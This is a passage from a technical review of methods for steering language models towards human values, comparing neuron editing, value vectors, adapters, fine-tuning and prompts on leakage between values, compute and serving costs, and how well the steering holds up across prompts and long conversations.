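A compromise is to add a small number to each diagonal entry of G before inverting it, which shrinks the coefficients but allows some leakage. If the request is for social justice alone, adding 0.1 nearly halves the overall size of the coefficients. The activation then moves by 0.72 instead of 1 along the target, and by up to 0.17 along the other values. The researchers calculated these movements but didn't test how the added number changes answers.

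### Editing fewer neurons

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, try to reduce leakage by changing a small part of each layer. Their method, NeVA, uses the fact that a feed-forward network's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\sum_k m_k\, u_k$$

Each neuron has a fixed output vector, u_k, and the text determines the neuron's activation, m_k. NeVA uses ConVA's matched pairs to train a linear classifier for the value at each layer, and keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 95% accurate. It then measures the cosine similarity, s_k, between each neuron's output vector and the classifier's direction. Neurons with a strongly positive similarity support the value, and those with a strongly negative similarity oppose it. NeVA usually selects the 3% of neurons with the largest absolute similarities.

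While the model writes, the software changes the activation of each selected neuron:

$$m_k \leftarrow m_k + \gamma\,|m_k|\,\text{sign}(s_k)$$

where γ is the editing strength, typically 0.9. A supporting neuron with an activation of 2 goes up to 3.8, and one at −2 goes up to −0.2. An opposing neuron at 2 goes down to 0.2. Every edit moves the output towards the value, but a neuron that is inactive on the current text stays inactive. NeVA is therefore still a form of activation steering, with a push that changes from token to token.

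On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6% of unsteered answers favoured achievement in dilemmas about that value. ConVA raised the share to 28% and NeVA to 52%. Editing the same number of random neurons hardly changed the answers. Selecting 5% of the neurons instead of 3% raised the share to 64%, but the proportion of fluent answers fell from 98% to 93%.

To measure leakage, Yang and colleagues compare the accidental gain in a value with the gain from steering towards it on purpose:

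$$L_{i\to j} = \frac{\max\left(S_i(j) - S_0(j),\; 0\right)}{S_j(j) - S_0(j)}$$

Here S_i(j) is the success rate for value j when the model is steered towards value i, and S₀(j) is the rate without steering. Suppose 20% of unsteered answers favour power. Steering towards power raises the share to 50%, and steering towards achievement raises it to 35%. The leakage from achievement to power is then 15/30, or 0.5. Leakage averaged 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA across all pairs of the ten Schwartz values. NeVA's leakage was mostly within the target's higher-order group, while ConVA's spread across groups.

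NeVA probably does leak less than ConVA, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. It divides the accidental gain by the deliberate gain, so a method that steers better gets a lower score for the same accidental gain. For achievement, the deliberate gain was 22 points with ConVA and 46 with NeVA. An accidental gain of 15 points would count as 0.68 for ConVA and 0.33 for NeVA. The researchers also removed ConVA's gate, which might have turned steering off for some of the questions about other values that they used to measure leakage.

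They also checked general knowledge with MMLU, averaging the scores over the ten values.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT | 63.0% | 47.2% | 70.2% |
| Plain addition (CAA) | 65.0% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ConVA, no gate | 64.1% | 49.9% | 72.3% |
| NeVA | 64.1% | 49.1% | 72.8% |

SFT lost the most on the two Llama models, but on Qwen it lost only 2.4 points while plain addition lost 6.9, which contradicts the paper's summary that SFT lost the most on every model. The SFT runs also used FULCRA, the dataset whose format suited ConVA's test so badly, so they are a poor guide to how much well-designed training would lower scores. Without its gate, ConVA lost no more than 1.6 points here. Jin and colleagues had found far greater damage on Llama-2-7b-chat, so the effect of ungated steering seems to vary a lot with the model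 and settings.

NeVA was designed to steer one value at a time. Yang and colleagues warn that the edits for several values could interact unpredictably if they are simply added together. They also accept that some leakage between neighbouring values can't be removed, because the values are related.

### Should related values move together?

If people who prioritise security also tend to prioritise conformity, a security vector that raises conformity a little might be an accurate picture of security. Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether value vectors have this structure. They placed their 20 values around Schwartz's circle at intervals of 18 degrees. If two values are k steps apart, the theory predicts a similarity of

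$$\cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart 0, and opposites −1. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, measured the similarity of every pair, and calculated the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
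|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs, sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Contrast pairs, mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO, trained on preference pairs | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT, trained on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer, one simulated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Contrast vectors partly reproduce the circle, unlike vectors trained to change the model's output. The match also improves with model size. For the mean difference, it rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the base model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

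Shared training data could produce some of this pattern. An argument in the dataset can be labelled with several values, and neighbouring values probably share more arguments. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell, but contrast vectors still matched the circle better than trained vectors did.

The structure also affected answers. The researchers steered towards each value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing the others. With contrast vectors, compatible values tended to rise and opposing ones to fall. With trained vectors, the changes had little relation to the circle, even though on Qwen these vectors promoted the target value almost as well: BiPO raised target accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the mean-difference method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors were also much weaker, raising target accuracy by 6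 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 for the contrast vectors.

These results are consistent with the overlap experiments if contrast vectors overlap in two ways. The first is a general shift from a neutral answer to an opinionated one, shared by all the vectors, which Abootorabi and colleagues removed by subtracting the average. The second reflects how the values are related. Inverting G removes both kinds of overlap. Subtracting only the average before steering would remove the shared shift and keep the overlap that reflects relations between values, but neither paper tests this as a way to control leakage.

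Whether to keep the relations depends on what the developer knows about the user. If they know only that someone cares about security, they can reasonably guess that the person also cares somewhat about conformity. But the circle describes tendencies across many people, and an individual may want a safe job and have no patience for rules. If a full value profile shows this, raising conformity along with security would replace a known preference with a guess.

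*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* therefore proposes that users who want two related values to increase together should request both. Making this choice explicit is better than leaving it to the geometry of the vectors, but the paper's correction works worst when the requested values are closely related.

### A map drawn from the model's own answers

Steering would be easier to control if developers could predict its side effects. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to learn these effects from two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The models answered a questionnaire on 17 values, including some outside Schwartz's list, such as resilience and social cynicism. They answered it both without a role and while playing 100 invented people, each time with one of 25 sparse autoencoder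 features strengthened.

They then used the Peter-Clark algorithm to turn the scores into a causal graph. The algorithm links two values only if their scores remain associated after accounting for other values, then infers each link's direction where the pattern of associations allows it. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

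The researchers tested both graphs on new roles and questions. The table shows how often other values changed along with a given value, both when the graph had predicted the change and when it had not.

| Model and method | Model's graph: predicted | Model's graph: not predicted | Reference graph: predicted | Reference graph: not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
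| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The model's own graph was useful, especially for features in Llama, but about half of the values it predicted would stay the same changed anyway. The reference graph was misleading, since the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from the human one. Their result is weaker evidence against the circle itself, because the circle only describes which values are compatible and which conflict, and GPT-4o had to add the causal arrows. The partial match between the circle and larger base models doesn't contradict this study, since instruction-tuned models match the circle less well.

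Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features changed about four in each model. Role prompts are not a fair test of prompting in general, because a role changes a person's job, gender and personality type at once, whereas a values prompt can name the one value that should change.

### The same test for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change values it wasn't meant to change, because of its data. If the preferred answers favour security and also happen to recommend following rules, the model can learn both. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how values change together under prompting, SFT and DPO. They had models rate actions in everyday scenarios on a five-point scale before and after each intervention. Each action expressed or violated a value, so they could convert the ratings into scores for the ten Schwartz values.

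Their main measure, the tax, starts with the correlation between the changes in each pair of values across scenarios. If the scenarios in which security rises most are also those in which conformity rises most, the two are strongly correlated. The tax is then

$$\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where R is the table of correlations and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As written, the tax can't be lower than 1, because each value correlates perfectly with itself. The reported taxes are around 0.1, so they presumably leave those entries out. In that case, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two values.

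The table shows results for reducing Qwen3-4B's emphasis on power. The gain is the average change in the intended direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Gain | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with eight examples | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SFT, best checkpoint | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| SFT, final checkpoint | −0.008 | 0.128 |
| DPO, best checkpoint | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| DPO, final checkpoint | 0.109 | 0.158 |

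DPO had the largest gain and the highest tax, while SFT barely changed the target. The paper's text reports a higher gain for SFT, which doesn't match these numbers. The prompt produced nearly three quarters of DPO's best gain with slightly less co-movement. Between DPO's best and final checkpoints, the tax rose while the gain fell, so longer training isn't necessarily better. However, the differences in tax are small, and this comparison covers one target value in one model.

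Chen and Shen count any co-movement between values as a tax, even when it is desirable, so their tax differs from leakage as the steering studies measure it. If an intervention raised conformity by the same amount in every scenario, the leakage would be large, but the changes in conformity wouldn't correlate with changes in other values. Chen and Shen also don't test activation steering, and Yang and colleagues report leakage for ConVA and NeVA but not for SFT. These results therefore don't show whether steering or fine-tuning leaks more.

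Training offers one way to control leakage without vectors. With BaseAlign's profile reward, a developer could set the target for conformity at its current level, and an answer that raised conformity along with security would then receive a lower reward. Ordinary DPO has no such target, so the developer has to balance the other values in the preference pairs.

### Choosing which values to push

Values must be chosen before any of these methods can combine them. In VISPA, a system from Zheng and colleagues, the choice depends on the question, as it does in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method. VISPA selects values automatically, then activates them with value vectors, without further training. It was designed for pluralistic alignment, which can mean presenting a range of reasonable views, adopting one requested view or matching how views are distributed in a population.

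How much overlap between vectors matters depends on whether a developer wants to present a range of views or advise one person. To present a range of views, a system can write a separate answer for each value and merge the texts, which avoids adding vectors. Advice for one person usually has to combine the chosen values in a single answer, and selecting values by relevance may bring closely related ones together. For example, a question about moving to a safer neighbourhood could raise both personal and societal security. If their vectors overlap as much as those for social justice and future generations did, plain addition may work better than the full correction.

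## What each method costs

Developers do some of the work once, when they collect data, train and search for good settings. They may have to repeat part of this work for a new value profile. Extra computation and memory are needed for every answer.

The table compares the methods for a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes a 200-token values prompt and two bytes of storage per number. The GPU memory figures for training exclude activations.

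| Method | Labelled data | Training and tuning | Added work per token | Added memory when serving | One more value profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values prompt | None | Trying out wordings | Under 1% | 26 MB per conversation | New wording |
| Value vectors | 100 to 140 contrast pairs per value | Minutes per vector, then a strength search | Almost no arithmetic, but 4% to 34% less speed in one test on a small model | 57 KB per value | New strengths |
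| LoRA adapters | About 140 pairs to 2,000 examples | Up to 10 GPU-hours each | 0.2%, or none if merged | 27 MB per adapter | New mixture or new run |
| SFT of all weights | Thousands of examples | 128 GB of GPU memory | None | 16 GB per version | New examples and run |
| DPO of all weights | Thousands of preference pairs | 144 GB of GPU memory | None | 16 GB per version | New pairs and run |
| Full RLHF | Tens of thousands of comparisons | 288 GB of GPU memory | None | 16 GB per version | New comparisons, reward model and run |
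| Guided decoding | Up to 80,000 labelled answers or more | Training a predictor | 20% to 300% | A predictor or second model | Usually a new predictor |

### Data and training

Jin and colleagues found each value vector in less than about 20 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Their SFT runs took up to 10 hours per value on an A100, a much more expensive data-centre GPU. For ten values, that is about 3 hours for the vectors and up to 100 hours for SFT. The SFT runs took this long partly because Jin and colleagues chose to train for ten epochs. Mittal and colleagues report that an entire SFT sweep, including evaluation, took 6.41 hours on one newer GPU, even though it covered three learning rates and 27 saved versions of each model.

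Producing good contrast pairs can take more work than computing the vector. Each candidate pair in VIAS contains two answers, and the filter rejects most candidates, so Qwen generated about 15 answers for every usable pair, Phi about 8 and Mistral about 7. Mittal and colleagues may not have needed so many pairs, because combining steering with a values prompt still scored slightly higher than the prompt alone on Qwen and Mistral when they used a quarter of the pairs.

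The original VIAS experiments took roughly 150 GPU-hours, about two thirds of which went to running the models that judged the answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh estimate that their experiments cost $900 and used 24 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the GPU time would come to $72, so most of the money presumably paid for the OpenAI models that wrote and rated text. If the 24 GPU-hours include all the training, the 19 Llama adapters took at most 1.3 GPU-hours each to train, on average.

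Adapters are cheap to train partly because they need little memory. With Adam, the usual optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter, for the weight, its gradient and several running values. Training all 8 billion parameters of Llama-3.1-8B therefore takes about 128 GB, more than a single A100 holds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rank-16 adapters for that model change four attention matrices in every layer and have 13.6 million parameters, so training them adds only 0.2 GB to the 16 GB needed for the frozen model.

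When DPO trains all the weights, it usually also keeps a frozen reference model in memory, which brings the total to 144 GB. RLHF with PPO typically adds a reward model and a trained network that predicts future reward. If each is as large as the language model, the total reaches 288 GB. RLHF also has to generate new answers throughout training, while DPO can reuse a fixed dataset.

Companies rarely publish what a full RLHF run costs, and the best-known figures, for OpenAI's InstructGPT, date from 2022. Annotators ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, or about 11,500 hours on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. That model had 175 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and both hardware and training methods have changed since then.

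### Finding the right strength

Tuning a steering vector can take hours, even if computing it takes only minutes. In the VIAS experiments, generating answers to 800 scenarios took about two minutes, and judging them took about six. At that rate, testing eight strengths with and without a values prompt takes just over two hours per model, not counting any search over layers.

The search for a steering strength is hard to skip because the best strength depends on the model and the prompt. When Mittal and colleagues added a values prompt, the best strength rose from 4 to 24 on Qwen but fell from 8 to 6 on Mistral. On Mistral, a strength of 12 reduced compliance to 36.4%.

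The amount of tuning depends on the steering method's design. ConVA has a target probability and a gate threshold for each value, so steering ten values requires 20 settings per model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose one strength and one range of layers for all 19 values, using 132 scenarios and giving equal weight to logic and to the gain in the target values. Their approach needs much less tuning, but it can't apply a stronger push to a value that needs one.

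Gates such as ConVA's also add computation to every question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance check calls a language model, whether they then use prompts, vectors or adapters. That call probably takes far more computation than adding the vectors.

When a developer replaces the underlying model, the old vectors and adapters no longer work with it. At Jin and colleagues' rate, rebuilding 19 vectors would take about 6 hours, and the developer would then have to search for the right steering strength again. Contrast pairs generated by another model, as in ConVA, can be reused. VIAS builds its pairs from the steered model's own answers, so the developer has to generate them again with the new model. A values prompt can be reused unchanged, although the same wording can have a stronger or weaker effect on the new model.

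### Why cheap steering is no argument against prompting

Wu (2025), who also led the AxBench study, estimates in *On representation steering* that prompts, vectors and adapters all add so little computation per token that the difference shouldn't decide between them. Papers on steering often present it as a method that needs little compute, and Wu asks what they are comparing it with.

Each token in a prompt adds to the memory and computation the model needs. Every layer stores two vectors for the token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to human values.) To process each new token, the model compares it with all the stored keys in each layer and takes a weighted average of the stored value vectors.

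Wu's figures need correcting. The text and the table give different values for the same case, a model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 16,384 tokens, and neither matches the formula. Wu also sets the key and value vectors at 64 numbers each, which fits a single attention head, but a typical model of this size has 32 heads, and its keys contain 4,096 numbers in total. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which account for most of the computation at short and moderate context lengths.

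A better estimate counts everything. If H is the length of the residual stream, a layer has about 12H² weights, and each cached token adds about 2H multiplications. A prompt of x tokens in a context of C tokens therefore makes up this share of the work:

$$\frac{2Hx}{12H^2 + 2HC} = \frac{x}{6H + C}$$

With H = 4,096 and C = 16,384, a 50-token prompt accounts for 50/40,960, or 0.12%.

| Source of the estimate | 50-token prompt | 400-token prompt |
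|---|---|---|
| Wu's text | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Wu's table | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| Wu's formula | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| All heads and feed-forward networks | 0.12% | 0.98% |

The corrected overhead is about a thousand times what Wu's text gives, but it is still under 1%. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives 0.41% for a 100-token prompt on Llama-2-7B, which agrees with the corrected formula for a short context. The same analysis gives about 0.00003% for adding a vector. Steering therefore needs thousands of times less extra arithmetic than a prompt, but using it instead of the prompt reduces total computation by less than half a percent.

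The model also has to read the prompt before it starts to answer, which Wu's calculation leaves out. In the same example, the 100-token prompt increases the reading done before the answer by 84%, presumably because the user's message is short. If many requests share a prompt, a server can store its keys and values so that the model reads it only once.

A prompt's share of the cache equals its share of the context, so 400 tokens out of 16,384 take up 2.4%, whereas Wu puts the share below 1%. Correcting the size of the keys lowers a vector's share of a 4,096-token cache from 0.02% to 0.0004%. Wu's LoRA example understates the overhead. It assumes an adapter at one layer that adds 0.003%, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters cover every layer and add about 0.17%.

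### Speed in practice

Measured slowdowns from steering are much larger than the arithmetic suggests. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, tested their steering software on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They built the software on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. The table shows total speed when the model handles many requests for long answers at once.

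| Setup | Tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 7,562 | – |
| One layer steered | 7,244 | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers steered | 7,074 | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 6,854 | 9.4% |
| Older library (pyreft), all layers | 653 | 91% |
| Older library (repeng), all layers | 317 | 96% |

The slowdown was larger with a single request. For long answers, steering one layer reduced the speed by nearly 14%, and using three vectors at all layers reduced it by 23%. For short answers, the three vectors reduced it by 34%. Adding a vector takes very little computation, but the software has to interrupt an optimised sequence of GPU operations to do it. This delay matters most in a small model, which does little other computation per token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found no measurable slowdown on the much larger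 Llama-3.3-70B when it served one request at a time.

The implementation can affect speed more than the method does. The older libraries ran at less than a tenth of vLLM's speed because they are built on slower software. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering and about 10 without it, and the gap grew when the server handled 16 requests at once.

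More elaborate steering methods can also be slower because of how they work. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) tested HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to produce the vector for a new concept. HyperSteer made the initial processing of the input more than three times slower, but added no time per token after that.

Guided decoding can require much more computation, even counting only arithmetic. Running a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model beside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the larger model's arithmetic. SDA calculates every token's probabilities twice, which doubles the arithmetic. Systems that write four candidate passages for each one they keep roughly quadruple it.

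### Serving a thousand users

An advice service with 1,000 users might store a profile of 19 values for each. The service runs Llama-3.1-8B and, like Poole and Jahanbakhsh, picks two target values for each question. It could use 19 value vectors, 19 adapters, one adapter per user, or prompts.

| Design | Training | Storage | Adding a 20th value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 vectors | About 6 GPU-hours | 1.1 MB | One more vector |
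| 19 adapters | At most 24 GPU-hours | 0.5 GB | One more adapter |
| One adapter per user | Up to 1,300 GPU-hours | 27 GB | Retraining 1,000 adapters |
| Prompts | None | Under 0.1 MB | One more definition |

The training times for vectors use Jin and colleagues' rate, and those for adapters use an upper limit derived from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's total. One adapter per user is the worst choice here, because the adapters would take up more space than the model and each would need preference pairs that match one person's profile. With any of the other designs, a new user only has to fill in the questionnaire.

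Prompts take almost no storage but use GPU memory during a conversation. In this model, a 200-token prompt occupies 26 MB of cache, about as much as one adapter. If 100 users are active at once, their prompts take 2.6 GB, five times as much as all 19 adapters.

Each question needs two of the 19 adapters, so a server that accepts only one adapter per request would need a merged adapter for every possible pair. Storing all 171 would take about 9 GB.

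### Different values in the same batch

Servers usually generate tokens for many users in one pass, called a batch, because the GPU then has to read the model's weights only once for all of them. If every user needs different values, the server has to steer each one separately within the batch. With 19 stored vectors, it can compute

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \sum_{i=1}^{19} s_{b,i}\, v_i$$

where h_b is the activation for request b and s_{b,i} is that request's strength for value i. Switching to another user's profile means changing at most 19 numbers. Merged weights can't vary in this way.

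Standard vLLM doesn't support steering because it doesn't let users modify activations, as Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in, which IBM hosts, adds steering, and each request can override the vector, layers and strength. The November 2026 version keeps vLLM's main speed optimisations, and Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown as small.

*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from the UK government, also lets requests in the same batch use different vectors. It looks up which tokens belong to each request and applies that request's vector only to them. According to the *vLLM-Lens* launch post, the plug-in works on Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters.

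Support for adapters is more established. *LoRazor* (2026) lists several systems that batch requests for different adapters, including Punica and S-LoRA, both from 2024. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) says that servers can keep thousands of adapters ready in memory, but that mixing adapters of different ranks in a batch slows down the lower-rank ones. Prompts need no special support and don't cause this slowdown, because servers already handle different text in every request.

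### Access to activations

Most commercial interfaces return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Developers who rely on these interfaces therefore can't use value vectors, which is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Fine-tuning has an advantage because a company can offer it without revealing the model's internals. Large cloud providers already store and serve adapters for their customers. A company could also offer steering without revealing the internals, by letting customers choose values from a list and set the strength of each, but it would have to build and tune the vectors itself.

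Developers who want full access can run an open model themselves, but this adds hardware costs. The test of vLLM-Lens on Kimi-K2.5 used 16 H100s, which are among the more expensive data-centre GPUs. A developer who would otherwise pay per request would spend far more on renting those machines than on computing the vectors.

### When a training run pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs more at the start, but the developer can spread that cost over every later answer. Once the developer merges an adapter into the weights, the model runs at its normal speed on any standard server, with no plug-in, gate or extra prompt.

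Fine-tuning can quickly make up for the computing time used in training if the alternative is steering. If training takes 10 GPU-hours and steering reduces a server's speed by 4.2%, as in the one-layer test of EasySteer, steering uses an extra 10 GPU-hours after about 230 hours of work, which is less than ten days on one GPU. On a large model that steering doesn't measurably slow, training might never save as much computing time as it used.

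A prompt has to be read many more times before it uses more compute than training. Reading 200 extra tokens takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 3.2 trillion operations, or 0.026 seconds on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, the model could read the prompt about 1.4 million times in the GPU time used by 10 GPU-hours of training. If every user has the same profile, the server can cache the prompt, which raises that number further.

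These calculations assume one profile and one model. Each additional profile that needs its own training run has to break even separately, and replacing the base model restarts the count. A company that applies the same values to millions of conversations can easily justify training. The advice service can't justify it for each user, because a person asking ten questions a day would take more than 380 years to reach 1.4 million answers.

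## Whether steered and trained values carry over to new situations

A method that works on short test dilemmas may fail in real use. A model that favours security when someone asks about leaving a job may not do so when the question is worded differently, in the tenth message of a conversation, or when the model manages the person's savings itself.

### New prompts

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They tested the models on questions with two possible answers, varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio between the answers' probabilities. If the slope is 2, raising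 the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by e² ≈ 7.4. If the slope is negative, steering towards a behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions. The answer format explained some of this. The target answer was A as often as B in the contrast pairs, but some vectors still worked much better when the target was B, and others when it was A. Balancing the letters therefore isn't enough to make the model respond evenly to the two formats.

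Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. That relationship was weak, but it is a problem for steering because people usually steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

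The follow-up study *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors worked best when the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. If pairs about savings and pairs about physical danger produced perpendicular differences, their average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, so a "security" vector would fit neither topic well. A developer can check for this before steering by comparing each pair's difference with the average.

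*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by cause. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction even before steering. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept at all for such prompts.

Fine-tuned values don't carry over automatically either. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models towards 15 values, which they define as traits an answer can express, such as honesty, creativity and privacy. They took four public preference datasets and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. If annotators had rejected that answer, the researchers swapped the labels. They then trained LoRA adapters with DPO and tested them on 6,360 writing requests about political issues. The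 table shows how often answers expressed the target value, averaged over all 15.

| Model | Unchanged | Values prompt | DPO | DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo-2-Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

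In the instruction-tuned models, training alone had almost no visible effect on the new requests, while a prompt had a large effect. DPO's penalty for changing the model may be part of the reason, since the table uses a β of 0.1. When Arora and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and kept the prompt, the share of answers expressing privacy rose from 15% to 50%. The measure may also favour prompts. A language model listed the values it identified in each answer, and an answer counted only if the list included the target value, so "innovation" presumably didn't count as creativity. A prompt that names the value makes that exact word more likely to appear.

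*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train 154 copies of Llama-2 7B, each on a different profile of the ten Schwartz values. On a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely than prompted models did, with an average squared error of 0.076 against 0.108. But the questionnaire differed little from the second of the two training stages, in which the models learned to rate their agreement with statements about values. Neither study used full RLHF.

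### Long conversations

Liscio and colleagues tested whether steering lasts when a user keeps pushing back. They wrote ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model played the user and talked for ten turns with one of three assistants, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B. The user and the assistant could be steered towards the same value or opposite ones, and in some conversations neither was steered. With four steering methods, this made 570 combinations, each run five times.

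Two of the methods were a fixed system prompt and plain contrastive activation addition. The other two adapted to the conversation. In one, a separate model read each reply and added a reminder to the prompt if the assistant was drifting from its value. In the other, the software multiplied the steering strength by σ(−p), where p measures how far the activation already points along the value vector. The vector is added at 88% of its full strength when p = −2, 50% when p = 0, and 12% when p = 2.

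After every reply, the researchers ran the conversation through the model again and used a linear classifier to score the two competing values. They subtracted one standardised score from the other, so a positive number meant, for example, more self-direction than security.

When the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the average score favoured the model's original lean, towards self-direction or universalism, in 39 of 48 cases, whichever of the two was pushing that way. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines the outcome. This slightly overstates the result, because they measured from zero and not from the unsteered score. If the two pushes cancelled exactly, the score would stay at its unsteered value, and the case would still count as favouring the bias. The result does show that steering seldom overcomes an opposing user and an opposing lean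 together.

Scores also changed a lot within conversations, which the averages don't show. With a prompt favouring self-direction and a user favouring security, Qwen's score was 2.10 after its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second onwards. Llama-70B's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while Llama-8B's held steady. Some of Qwen's drop was unrelated to steering, since its score also fell by 0.87 during unsteered conversations. Steering failed more clearly when both the prompt and the user favoured power. Llama-8B moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back, and by turn seven it favoured universalism, which neither the prompt nor the user had supported.

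Activation steering drifted back less in that condition, but it often damaged the text. The table shows a judge model's coherence scores for the replies, from 0 to 100, when plain activation steering promoted the same value that the user favoured.

| Steered towards | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 87.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Security | 25.0 | 28.5 | 79.3 |
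| Universalism | 86.0 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Power | 61.1 | 84.8 | 91.7 |

Unsteered conversations scored about 84 for coherence on Qwen and 93 on the Llama models, and prompting never brought the score below 77. The low scores under steering came from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Adapting the steering strength helped, but coherence on Qwen was still only 46 when the target was security. Repetitive replies may also keep a steady value score because they reuse the same words, so a lack of drift is meaningful only where the text stayed readable. Llama-8B stayed readable when steered towards power, with a coherence score of 84.8, and its value score moved by only 0.13 between the first and last turns, compared with 1.15 for the prompt.

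These scores are limited because the classifier learned from separate labelled texts rather than conversations, and nobody compared its scores with human judgements of the replies. Real users may also be more persuasive or less consistent than a simulated one.

Liscio and colleagues didn't test an assistant fine-tuned towards either value. The models' original lean is indirect evidence of how trained values hold up, since earlier training put that lean in the weights and it kept returning under pressure. An adapter also acts at every token, as a value vector does, so it may hold up better than a prompt, which falls further back as the conversation grows. That would need testing, especially as Qwen's lean towards self-direction faded even without opposition.

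### From words to choices

When a model acts for a person, its values matter only if they affect its choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single vector changes both how a model describes itself and what it chooses, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with one questionnaire on personality and another on willingness to take risks, and choices with two gambling tasks from psychology. In these tasks, a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and going further can earn more but risks a loss.

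They built vectors in nine ways and compared each with random vectors of the same size. An effect counted if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test exceeded this threshold.

| Source of the vector | Self-description | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
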